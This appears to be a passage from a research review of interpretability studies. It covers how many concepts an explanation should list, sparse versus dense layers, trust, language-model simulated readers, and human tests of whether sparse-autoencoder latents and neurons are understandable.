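Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment on the number of concepts, reported in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They recruited 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. On average, the participants knew little about machine learning. Their task was to predict the output of a model that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, but each question covered only four of these. Three groups used lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and a fourth saw example images instead.

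For each photograph, people in the concept groups had two tasks:

1. Tick every concept on the list that they could see in the photograph. The screen showed a score for each of the four kinds of scene, which changed as they ticked.
2. Say which of the four the model would choose.

Ramaswamy and colleagues took the scores from a simple linear model they had trained to copy the scene model's answers, using human labels for the concepts. They varied an l1 penalty on the linear model's weights to get lists of different lengths, according to the supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*.

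| Explanation | People | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | 25 | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

People with longer lists spent more time on each photograph but recognised a smaller share of the concepts in it. They spent less time per concept, about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts compared with 2.2 seconds with 8, so haste may explain part of the drop. The lists also contained different concepts, and if the extra ones on the longer lists were harder to see, recognition would have fallen even if people had taken equal care. The recognition score is the share of concepts in the photograph that people ticked, so it doesn't count mistaken ticks.

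The accuracy of participants' predictions hardly changed with the length of the list. Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated each prediction from the concepts the participant ticked, taking the kind of scene with the highest score. They used only photographs for which perfect ticking would give the model's answer, so 100% accuracy was possible, and guessing would give 25%. People with 32 concepts missed more of them, but they also had more evidence, which probably made up for the misses. Because software added up the weights, the experiment doesn't test whether people can combine 32 weights themselves.

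The experiment was also too small to detect moderate differences in prediction scores, which varied widely within each group (standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points). With groups of 25 and 50 people, it could easily have missed a real difference of ten points between 8 and 32 concepts. Nor was it large enough to show whether the gap between 64.8% with 8 concepts and 60.0% with example images was real, so it is unclear whether the concepts helped at all.

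Finally, the participants chose their preferred explanation length. They saw a bar chart of how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts gave the model's answer, so they could weigh length against correctness. The largest group, 33%, chose 16 concepts, while 28% chose 8 and 21% chose 32. Only 6% chose 64, which leaves about 12% for 4. One participant wrote "the lesser, the better", and another chose 32 because it was the most correct. People might have chosen differently if they had seen a different bar chart.

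Based on these results, Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts, and others have since cited 32 as an upper limit. The support for this limit comes from recognition and preference, since prediction was about the same at all three lengths. Even the recognition results don't establish 32 as the limit, because the largest drop was between 8 and 16 concepts and nobody tested recognition with more than 32. The clearest sign of strain at 32 is that participants in that group saw five photographs each instead of ten, because the full set "got too long and overwhelming".

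The limit of 32 applies to the size of the whole vocabulary rather than to L0, because participants had to judge every concept on the list, including the absent ones. A bottleneck model with 312 concepts might show the reader only the six that are active, and checking those is probably easier than searching a photograph for 32 things. But the concepts in the experiment had everyday names such as "bed", and a list of 32 latents from a sparse autoencoder could be much harder to use.

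### Five features from a sparse or a dense layer

In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) kept the length of the list fixed and changed the model it came from. They took a network trained on ImageNet, whose dense last layer uses 2,048 learned features to recognise each class, and replaced that layer with a sparse one fitted with an elastic net penalty on the weights. The sparse layer used an average of about 39 features per class.

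People then tried to guess each model's choices:

1. The researchers picked one of 100 classes and showed five features that the model used to recognise it, chosen at random from those whose weight was more than 5% of the largest. Each feature appeared as a synthetic image that activates it strongly, with a number for its importance.
2. The participants saw three photographs and chose the one that best matched the five features. They were not told the class, so they couldn't rely on what they knew about it.
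3. A guess was correct if the model gave that photograph the highest probability of belonging to the class.

For the sparse layer, 63.0% of the guesses were correct. For the dense layer, 35.6% were correct, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. When the correct photograph belonged to a different class, 57.3% of the guesses were correct for the sparse layer and 30.6% for the dense layer. Each guess combined the votes of up to five people, weighted by their confidence, so one person alone would probably do worse.

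Both groups saw five features, so the gain came from how well those five represent the model, not from having less to read. Five of about 39 features can reveal a fair amount about how the sparse layer recognises a class, but five of the dense layer's 2,048 reveal very little.

Wong and colleagues also measured this without people. They recorded the model's accuracy using only the features with the largest weights (ten for images, five for text), then using only the remaining features. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

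| Task | Dense: all | Dense: largest | Dense: rest | Sparse: all | Sparse: largest | Sparse: rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
| ImageNet, robust | 61.2 | 29.0 | 34.7 | 60.0 | 45.8 | 19.8 |
| Ten kinds of scene | 83.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 10.0 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 91.5 | 53.1 | 91.3 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 50.9 |
| Toxic comments | 83.3 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 82.5 | 82.3 | 50.0 |
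| Severely toxic comments | 71.5 | 50.0 | 50.1 | 67.6 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The study with people used a robust ImageNet network, one trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, because its features are easier to visualise. For this network, the ten largest features keep about three quarters of the sparse layer's accuracy but less than half of the dense layer's. The difference between the layers is largest for sentiment, where the dense layer's five largest features do little better than guessing and the remaining features are almost as accurate as the full set. Srivastava and colleagues found a similar problem when they cut bottleneck models to five weights per class after training.

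The top few features of a sparse layer aren't always enough. For severely toxic comments, the five largest features do no better than guessing, even in the sparse model.

The sparse layer may also have picked features that are easier to interpret. In the sentiment model, the dense layer's second most important feature for positive sentences responded to negative words, while the sparse layer's main features responded to positive ones. Five features also cover more of the model when the layer is sparse, and the study with people cannot separate the two effects.

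Wong and colleagues applied the method to a classifier of toxic comments that was already known to treat mentions of identity groups as evidence of toxicity. For the sparse layer, 27% of the words that described the main toxicity features referred to such groups. For the dense layer, only 7.5% did, even across the ten largest features, so a reader could easily have missed the problem.

Wong and colleagues then examined a version of the classifier that other researchers had retrained to remove this bias. Its sparse layer used identity words as evidence against toxicity. To test this, they added the word "christianity" to comments that the model had correctly labelled as toxic. In three examples they give, the toxicity score fell from just above 0.5 to just below it, which changed the label. In this case, Wong and colleagues could suspect a fault from a short list and confirm it with a simple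 experiment.

However, the sparse layer replaces the dense one and can make different decisions. Someone checking the original model would still need evidence that the two layers behave alike on the cases that matter.

### One short list among many

A reader may take a short list to be the only reason for an answer when other lists would explain it about as well. For example, the dense layer for ten kinds of scene is 83.6% accurate with only its ten largest features and 81.2% accurate with all its features except those ten. Someone who saw only the ten largest might wrongly conclude that the model depends on them.

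Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) counted such alternatives in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. They call a set of concepts sufficient if the model gives the same answer after every other concept in the vocabulary is erased from its activations. They looked for minimal sets, which stop being sufficient if any concept is removed. For one photograph of a ship, "harbour" alone was sufficient.

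They applied this to photographs of cars that an image classifier had labelled correctly, using a vocabulary of 300 concepts. With one method of erasing concepts, they found an average of 216 sufficient sets of at most two concepts per photograph, any of which would make a very short explanation.

The count depends heavily on how the concepts are erased. A second method produced almost no sets that small. In a search that allowed larger sets, the first method gave about 548 sets per photograph and the second about 92, so even the second gave many explanations. All these counts depend on the assumption that restoring an erased concept never changes the answer away from the original, which Canizales and colleagues support with tests but do not prove for every case.

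The explanation also depends on the choice of data. Ramaswamy and colleagues used the same l1 method to explain one scene model with two collections of labelled photographs. With one collection, the main concepts for "hockey arena" included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink". With the other, they were "plaything" and "road".

A short list is safer to read as a set of concepts that may be enough for the answer than as proof that the others didn't matter. Short lists have an advantage for someone looking for a general pattern, since Canizales and colleagues found that the shortest sets tended to be shared by the most images.

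### Length and trust

Panousis and Marcos studied trust to test Clarity, their score that combines sparsity, precision and accuracy. They recruited 50 people and gave each 30 cases based on bird photographs. For each case, the participant saw the model's active concepts, up to 70, and how much each contributed to the answer. The participant then judged from the concepts alone whether the model had classified the bird correctly, on a scale from −2 (almost surely wrong) to 2 (almost surely right). A model's trust score is the average of these ratings.

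| Measure | Correlation with trust | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 | 0.0001 |
| Precision | 0.94 | 0.0005 |
| Sparsity | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy | −0.47 | 0.24 |

Panousis and Marcos found that people tended to trust models with sparser explanations more, but the correlation was not statistically significant. When they controlled for Clarity, the estimated effect of sparsity on trust was almost exactly zero (p = 0.993). They conclude that Clarity drives trust, not the length of the list.

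The correlations compare models. Panousis and Marcos applied every model to the same 100 photographs and obtained 800 cases, so there were only eight models. The p-values in the table also fit a sample of eight. With so few models, the true correlation between sparsity and trust could be anywhere from slightly negative to above 0.9, and the difference between 0.97 for Clarity and 0.94 for precision means little.

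The eight models also fall into two groups. Those that used concept scores from a supervised predictor averaged 0.79 for trust and 0.56 for Clarity, while those that used CLIP's scores averaged −0.03 and 0.25. Clarity varied little within each group, so much of the correlation may come from the difference between the groups. As described earlier, the supervised models' active concepts were much more often present in the photograph, which is a good reason to trust those models more.

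Controlling for Clarity is also an odd way to test sparsity, because sparsity is one of the three parts of Clarity. A version of the score without sparsity correlated just as strongly with trust, which is more convincing evidence. The length of the list therefore seems to have mattered less than whether its concepts were right. But a rough calculation from the published figures doesn't rule out a moderate effect, with trust changing by about a third of a standard deviation, in either direction, for each standard deviation of sparsity.

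Trust in this study means believing that the model was right, which is different from understanding it. Someone who understood a model would trust it only when it was right, but Panousis and Marcos report average ratings for each model, not how often individual ratings were correct. Trust and accuracy had a slight negative correlation across the models, though eight models are too few to establish that relationship.

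Other experiments show that explanations can increase people's trust in a model without improving their understanding of it. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment with 41 participants in which a misleading explanation made people 9.8 times more likely to trust a model, even though the model made the same wrong decisions with and without the explanation. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Bansal and colleagues of more than 1,500 people. Those who saw an explanation for each recommendation were more likely to accept it, even when it was wrong.

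A longer explanation can increase this effect. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a study of primary care physicians who used a computer system to diagnose balance disorders. Some saw a full explanation of the inputs behind each diagnosis, while others saw fewer details. Those given the full explanation came to rely on the system too much and accepted its results even though they knew it could be wrong. In such cases, a shorter explanation may be better because it is less persuasive.

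People's stated preferences don't help much in choosing a list's length. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review, reports that users of training simulators preferred short explanations to long ones, but the short ones had one element and the long ones had two. By contrast, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* reports that participants preferred too many explanations to too few. It also cites a survey by Rong and colleagues (2024), which found that user studies often give inconsistent results for trust, usability, understanding and how well people perform with an AI's help.

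An explanation might also be too short to be trusted. Chiaburu and colleagues cite Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI*, for the claim that sacrificing completeness for sparsity erodes trust as much as an overly complex explanation does. This is plausible, since a reader may become suspicious when the list omits an obvious feature, but Chiaburu and colleagues give no figures for it. The preferences that Ramaswamy and colleagues recorded are loosely consistent with the claim, as few people chose either the shortest or the longest list. However, those participants chose between explanations and did not rate their trust in a model.

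### Language models in place of readers

Experiments with people are expensive, so researchers have begun to replace the participants with language models. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, measured simulatability, which is how well someone can predict a model's output from an explanation of it. Their main simulated reader was GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, and the models it had to predict were text classifiers. In the fullest version, each test had three phases:

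1. The reader learns what the task is, which concepts matter for each class, and which words activate each concept most strongly.
2. It sees example texts with the classifier's answers and the concepts that mattered for each one.
3. It predicts the classifier's answers on new texts, without any explanation of those texts.

The last phase is stricter than the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, where people could see the concept scores for each photograph while making their prediction. In Poché and colleagues' test, the reader has to apply what it has learned about the classifier to new cases.

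Poché and colleagues used the method to rank several ways of extracting concepts from a model. It cost about $7 for 24,560 experimental settings, far less than a study with people. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes activations as sums of positive parts, ranked first. Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis tied for second. Principal components analysis and a closely related method ranked below a baseline with no explanation.

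Poché and colleagues suggest that the best methods do well because their concepts are positive and few are active at once. This fits the case for sparsity, but the methods also differ in other ways. Independent component analysis, for example, did as well as sparse autoencoders even though it allows negative activations. Across methods, simulatability tended to be higher when the concepts preserved more of the classifier's information and when the explanations were less complex.

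They also varied the number of extracted concepts from 3 to 500, and the best number was often very high. But the prompt left out every concept below a threshold of importance, so a large dictionary could still produce a short list, and the reader did not necessarily do best when shown hundreds of concepts.

The explanations helped GPT-4o-mini only when the researchers hid the class names. With the real names, it seemed to classify directly, without using the concepts. A person who knows the subject might do the same, so a study that uses familiar classes can overestimate how much people learn from the explanation. Wong and colleagues avoided this problem by not naming the class.

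Poché and colleagues cite earlier work in which the results of tests with language models correlated with those of studies with people, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown that people would rank these methods in the same order. Chiaburu and colleagues found a moderate correlation between a language model's results and those of 16 people, but their test covered single concepts rather than whole lists.

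Language models are especially poor substitutes for people in tests of how long a list should be. A person checking 32 concepts takes longer than with a shorter list, may start to hurry and misses more of them, whereas a language model can read a long prompt in seconds and doesn't get tired. Tests with language models can help researchers choose which explanations to try on people, but finding the length at which readers start to struggle requires human participants.

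## Whether people can read the individual concepts

A list of six active concepts is little use to someone who can't tell what any of them stands for. Sparsity is also meant to make each concept easier to understand. If a unit responds to only one thing, the inputs that activate it most should have something obvious in common, and a person who looks at them should be able to say what it is. Most of the experiments on list length can't show whether people can do this, because their concepts had everyday names.

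Researchers test whether people can understand a single unit by showing them inputs that activate it and checking what they have understood. Few of these studies vary only the model's sparsity. Most compare learned directions with raw neurons, which differ in sparsity and in several other ways.

### A forced-choice test and its shortcut

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine vision models. The units were the models' own, not learned directions. Each trial worked like this:

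1. The right side of the screen showed nine images that strongly activate the unit, and the left side showed nine that activate it least.
2. Two new images appeared in the middle, one strongly activating and one weakly activating.
3. The participant chose the image that they thought activated the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time.

With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. Zimmermann and colleagues had thought that larger models might be easier to read, since having more neurons reduces the need for superposition. They found no such effect, and the newest models were no easier to read than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. The 80% figure comes from the easiest version of the task, and accuracy fell sharply when the two new images activated the unit less extremely.

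People can pass this test without knowing what the unit responds to. Suppose the nine weakly activating images all show monkeys, and one of the two new images also shows a monkey. A participant can rule that image out and choose the other.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this shortcut helps. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, around 25,000th out of 50,000, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should then have scored 50%, the chance level, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. Both scores were significantly above chance.

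Raw scores don't compare models fairly, because the shortcut helps more with some models than others. Zimmermann and colleagues reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract each model's baseline, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead, at about 26 points above its baseline compared with about 23 for ResNet-50. But subtraction is a rough correction, because someone who understands a unit doesn't need the shortcut. If understanding and elimination instead work independently, and people guess when both fail, then participants understood about 57% of the units in each model. Both corrections remove ResNet-50's three-point lead, but only subtraction reverses the order.

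### Learned directions and raw neurons

An earlier study by several of the same researchers, *Local vs distributed representations* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024), used the forced-choice test to compare neurons with learned directions. The version revised in March 2026 recruited 481 people, of whom 392 passed the quality checks. The researchers started with about 80 neurons per network and found a matching direction for each one:

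1. They took the 300 images that activated the neuron most.
2. They used non-negative matrix factorisation to describe the layer's activations on those images as sums of learned directions.
3. They chose the direction that was most often the strongest on those images.

For example, if a neuron responds to both dogs and cars, the chosen direction should respond to only one of them. The table shows how often people picked the right image.

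| Test | Network | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Matched categories | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Matched categories | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The second and third experiments were designed to block the shortcut. If the strongly activating images show monkeys, the weakly activating ones should too, so that ruling out monkeys no longer helps. Where there weren't enough images from the same category, the researchers used a broader one. The advantage of learned directions on ResNet50 grew from 4.7 points to 8.9, so the shortcut probably doesn't explain that advantage. However, the matching was only partly successful, and the researchers did not measure separate baselines for neurons and directions.

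Learned directions were easier to read in deeper layers, with correlations between accuracy and depth of 0.35 for ResNet50 and 0.38 for VGG16. For neurons, the correlations were weaker and not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. ResNet50 was more readable than VGG16 when people saw learned directions, but about equally readable when they saw neurons.

A readable direction is less useful if the network hardly relies on it. *Local vs distributed representations* therefore also measured how much the score for an image's class fell when the researchers set a neuron or direction to zero. In the paper's revised version, the directions mattered about as much as the neurons in ResNet50 and slightly more in VGG16. The first version had reported that models relied significantly more on the directions.

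It is unclear how much of the gain comes from sparsity, because the study never varied it. Non-negative matrix factorisation tends to give sparse activations because it forbids negative values, but the method here had no sparsity penalty. The first version of the paper called the learned directions "sparse distributed representations", and the revised version more accurately calls them "dictionary-based". The study tested only the dominant direction for each neuron. Someone reading a whole dictionary would also see the weaker directions, which may be harder to interpret.

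For language models, *Local vs distributed representations* describes an earlier comparison by Bricken and colleagues. One of them rated 162 units and found sparse autoencoder latents substantially easier to interpret than neurons. The examples came from each unit's whole activation range, which is a harder test than using only the strongest activations. However, the only rater had helped develop the method.

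Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, replaced the human participants with an automatic index of how much the five images that most activate a unit resemble one another. On an early layer of a network trained on small photographs, the latents of an l1 autoencoder scored higher than neurons. They checked their measure of image similarity by using it to predict the choices people had made in Zimmermann and colleagues' study. They chose an early layer because the measure predicted those choices moderately well for early layers and less well for later ones.

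They also grouped activations into clusters and found that the clusters were easier to interpret than neurons, even in an untrained network. Training mainly changed what the images in a cluster had in common, from colour to the kind of object. Heap and colleagues similarly found readable latents in random language models, so a readable unit can reflect structure in the data rather than anything the network has learned.

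### Changing the sparsity

In the experiment closest to this question, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (*Jumping Ahead*) had people rate latents from 81 autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 9B. The autoencoders covered three designs (gated, TopK and JumpReLU), nine places in the model and three sparsity levels (L0 near 20, 75 or 150). Five raters each judged one latent from every autoencoder, in random order and without knowing which design it came from. They answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the latent was mostly monosemantic.

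The three designs had similar ratings. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did not report the ratings separately for each L0, so the published results don't show whether the sparser autoencoders had clearer latents. There were 135 ratings at each level, so a comparison between two levels could easily fail to detect a moderate effect of sparsity. If about half the answers were "yes", the share of "yes" answers would have to differ by about 17 percentage points for the comparison to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

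They also had a language model, Gemini Flash, describe 1,000 latents from each of 154 autoencoders and then predict where each latent would be active. These results also combine autoencoders with very different L0 values. Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same texts it had used to write the descriptions, so a description could score well without applying to new texts.

Klindt and colleagues trained autoencoders with several l1 penalty strengths (λ) and several dictionary sizes, then computed the index for each. The index changed with λ much as the recovery of known features had in an earlier experiment on artificial data. By this measure, the strength of the penalty affects how clear the latents are.

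None of the l1 autoencoders matched K-means, a simple method that sorts activations into a fixed number of groups and uses the centre of each group as a direction. The best autoencoder had an average index of −0.0188, compared with −0.0159 for K-means, on an arbitrary scale where higher is better. K-means assigns every image to exactly one group, which is like describing it with a single active concept. This is the sparsest possible description, but it cannot combine "red", "bird" and "water" to describe a photograph of a red bird on water. The index also favours K-means somewhat, because units score higher when their strongest images look alike, and K-means groups images with similar activations.

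### What automatic scores reward

Chiaburu and colleagues compared three types of autoencoder at very different levels of sparsity. One had an l1 penalty so weak that half of its latents were active. Another used TopK and kept a fifth active. The third used matching pursuit, which repeatedly selects the latent that best explains what remains of the input. All three had 12,288 latents, and the researchers trained each on the outputs of three vision models for three sets of images.

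They measured readability with a description score:

1. A language model reads captions for the parts of five images, along with how active the latent is in each part, and describes what the latent responds to.
2. It then uses this description to predict the latent's activation in ten other images, half of them strongly activating and half random.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

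They also computed a monosemanticity score, based on how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another. The table gives each score's average over the nine combinations of vision model and image set.

| Autoencoder | Active latents per image patch | Description score | Monosemanticity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | about 6,100 | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| TopK | about 2,400 | 0.08 | 0.022 |
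| Matching pursuit | 100 | 0.35 | 0.006 |

The sparsest autoencoder has the best description score, but the densest comes second, so sparsity and description score are not strongly correlated. This is weak evidence against a benefit from sparsity. Each level of sparsity comes from a different type of autoencoder, so the comparison can't separate the effect of sparsity from the effect of autoencoder type. Two of the three levels are also far denser than usual. The TopK autoencoders discussed earlier typically keep 32 to 160 latents, compared with 2,400 here.

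Sparser autoencoders get lower monosemanticity scores, so matching pursuit scores lowest. The formula that Chiaburu and colleagues use partly explains this. It multiplies the similarity of each pair of images by the latent's activation on both, then averages over all pairs, including those on which the latent is inactive. A latent that is fully active on 1% of images would score about 0.0001, even if those images were identical. A latent that is fully active on half of all images, with an average similarity of 0.3, would score 0.075. The formula therefore penalises the per-concept sparsity that an l1 penalty is supposed to encourage.

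Most of the measures in the study were weakly or moderately correlated, but three pairs were strongly correlated, including sparsity and coherence. Coherence is the largest overlap between any two directions in the dictionary. The sparser autoencoders had higher coherence, although in theory sparse autoencoders should have both sparse activations and nearly perpendicular directions. However, coherence depends only on the most similar pair of directions, so a single duplicated latent raises it to its maximum of 1.

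Chiaburu and colleagues checked the description score against people in a small study. Sixteen participants described two latents, one that responded to branches and one to water, and predicted their activations in 20 images. For the 14 images in which the latent was active somewhere, the participants' scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The language model scored higher than the average participant on both latents, so the description score may overestimate how well a person would understand a latent. Because both latents were fairly simple, the study provides little evidence about how the score performs on obscure ones.

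### Concepts that are active on few inputs

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that latents active on more than 10% of tokens tended to be harder to interpret, but became easier to interpret in sparser autoencoders. This supports a link between per-concept sparsity and clarity, at least for the most frequently active latents. Sun and colleagues showed that many unclear latents reflect real signals in the model, so an unclear latent isn't necessarily an artefact.

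*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) provides some information about less extreme frequencies. Boltz-1 predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, which are chains of amino acids. Jedryszek and Crook studied a TopK autoencoder that keeps 256 of 2,048 latents at each position. They showed the judge, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6), five short stretches of protein, four of which strongly activated the latent, and asked it to find the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

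In an early comparison made for a different purpose, they noticed that almost none of the frequently active latents were clearly interpretable, but they give no count. They then tested 141 latents that were active less often. The judge found the intruder at least half the time for only 17 of them, so being active less often was far from enough to make a latent clear. Under a more lenient standard, which required the judge to do significantly better than guessing, 61 passed.

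The language-model judge also seems to have used little information beyond which amino acids were highlighted. A simple rule that compared only those amino acids found the intruder 36.3% of the time, slightly more often than the judge, at 34.3%. The rule passed 16 of the 17 latents that the judge had passed. When the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid was the same as in the other four stretches, the judge did no better than guessing. A latent that responds to a subtle structural pattern could fail this test even if a biologist would recognise the pattern at once.

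The judge's settings also mattered. On control latents that respond to a single amino acid, it found the intruder 17% of the time when its answer was limited to 16 tokens and 97% of the time when the limit was 512. A low automatic score can therefore result from how researchers run the test rather than from the latent.

Jedryszek and Crook then checked the written descriptions of the 17 latents that passed, using databases of known protein features. Seven latents responded broadly to one amino acid. The other ten responded to it only in particular contexts, covering at most 18% of its occurrences. The descriptions' claims about context held up for nine of these ten, but for only two of the six broad latents they could check. This suggests that a latent with a narrower role is easier to describe correctly, although the sample is small and they identified the two groups after seeing the data.

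A narrow latent can still miss many occurrences of the pattern it responds to. One latent's description linked it to the amino acid sequence histidine, arginine, aspartate. Within proteins containing that sequence, the latent activated only on the sequence's histidine, but it detected only 9 of the 23 occurrences in the data. As with absorption, someone who looked only at the inputs that activate the latent would not notice the other 14.

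Klindt and colleagues found that neurons that tended to be active alone had a higher index than neurons whose activity tended to rise and fall with the rest of the layer, which is another sign that sparsity and clarity go together. They also report that clearer units are active in smaller regions of a map of images, and they present this as evidence that interpretable units are sparser. This second result is close to circular because they built the map from the same kind of image similarity that the index uses, so a unit whose strongest images look alike will have both a high index and a small region on the map.

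### Different clarity at the same L0

Colin and colleagues designed two new tests to avoid the problem with forced choice. They trained TopK autoencoders on six vision transformers and kept 38 latents for each patch of an image. Two of the transformers had learned from labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which people use as a starting point for many different tasks. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a latent, heat maps showing where it was active, and a synthetic image that activated it. They then did one of two tasks:

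- **Clicking.** They clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the latent to be active. A score of 50 is chance.
- **Describing.** They wrote a short description of the latent and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. One score measured how well the description matched the activating images, and another measured how similar different people's descriptions were.

The results come from about 13,400 responses by 377 people who passed the quality checks.

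| Model | Clicking | Match with images | Agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, labelled images | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

Every model has the same L0, but the clicking scores range from 71 to 86, so choosing an L0 doesn't determine how clear the latents will be. The experiments of Jacquier and colleagues support this, since an l1 penalty on unselected latents raised their automatic score while the number of active latents stayed fixed. The four foundation models all did worse than ViT-B, the similarly sized model trained on labelled images. Accuracy on image classification and two other vision tasks did not significantly predict how readable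 a model's latents were.

A better predictor was how focal the latents were, meaning how much of their activity fell within a small part of the image. Colin and colleagues measured this with a rescaled version of the l1/l2 ratio described earlier. For a heat map with n pixels, it is

(√n − l1/l2) / (√n − 1)

which is 0 if the heat map is even across the whole image and 1 if everything falls on a single pixel. The correlation between this measure and the models' scores was 0.91 for clicking, 0.99 for the match between descriptions and images, and 0.82 for agreement between people. This is a kind of sparsity too, but it concerns where in an image a latent is active, not how many latents are active at once. A latent that responds only to a bird's beak gives the reader something specific to look at. If a latent responds to most of the photograph, the reader has to guess which of the many things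 in it matters.

With only six models and several candidate predictors, a strong correlation could have arisen by chance, though 0.99 would be unusual. The clicking test may also be unfair to concepts such as "fog", which are easy to understand but have no particular location. But the descriptions showed the same pattern, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Colin and colleagues computed the match with images from small crops around the most active point, which might also favour focal latents, but the full images gave similar results. They excluded latents active on more than 10% of patches, so the study provides no evidence about the most frequently active ones.

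Training a model to learn features that respond to local parts of an image may make latents clearer without changing L0. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages such features, and it scored 79.6 for clicking, while its predecessor DINOv2 scored 71. The two models also differ in other ways, so a direct test would have to train the same model with and without that part of the objective.

People's confidence did not reliably show how well they had understood a latent. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, yet it had the lowest scores for clicking and for agreement between people. Across the six models, confidence correlated only weakly with either measure of the descriptions. Raters in *Jumping Ahead* judged whether a latent seemed monosemantic but did not have to predict anything. If they were as easily misled as the participants here, some of the latents they marked "yes" may only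 have seemed monosemantic.
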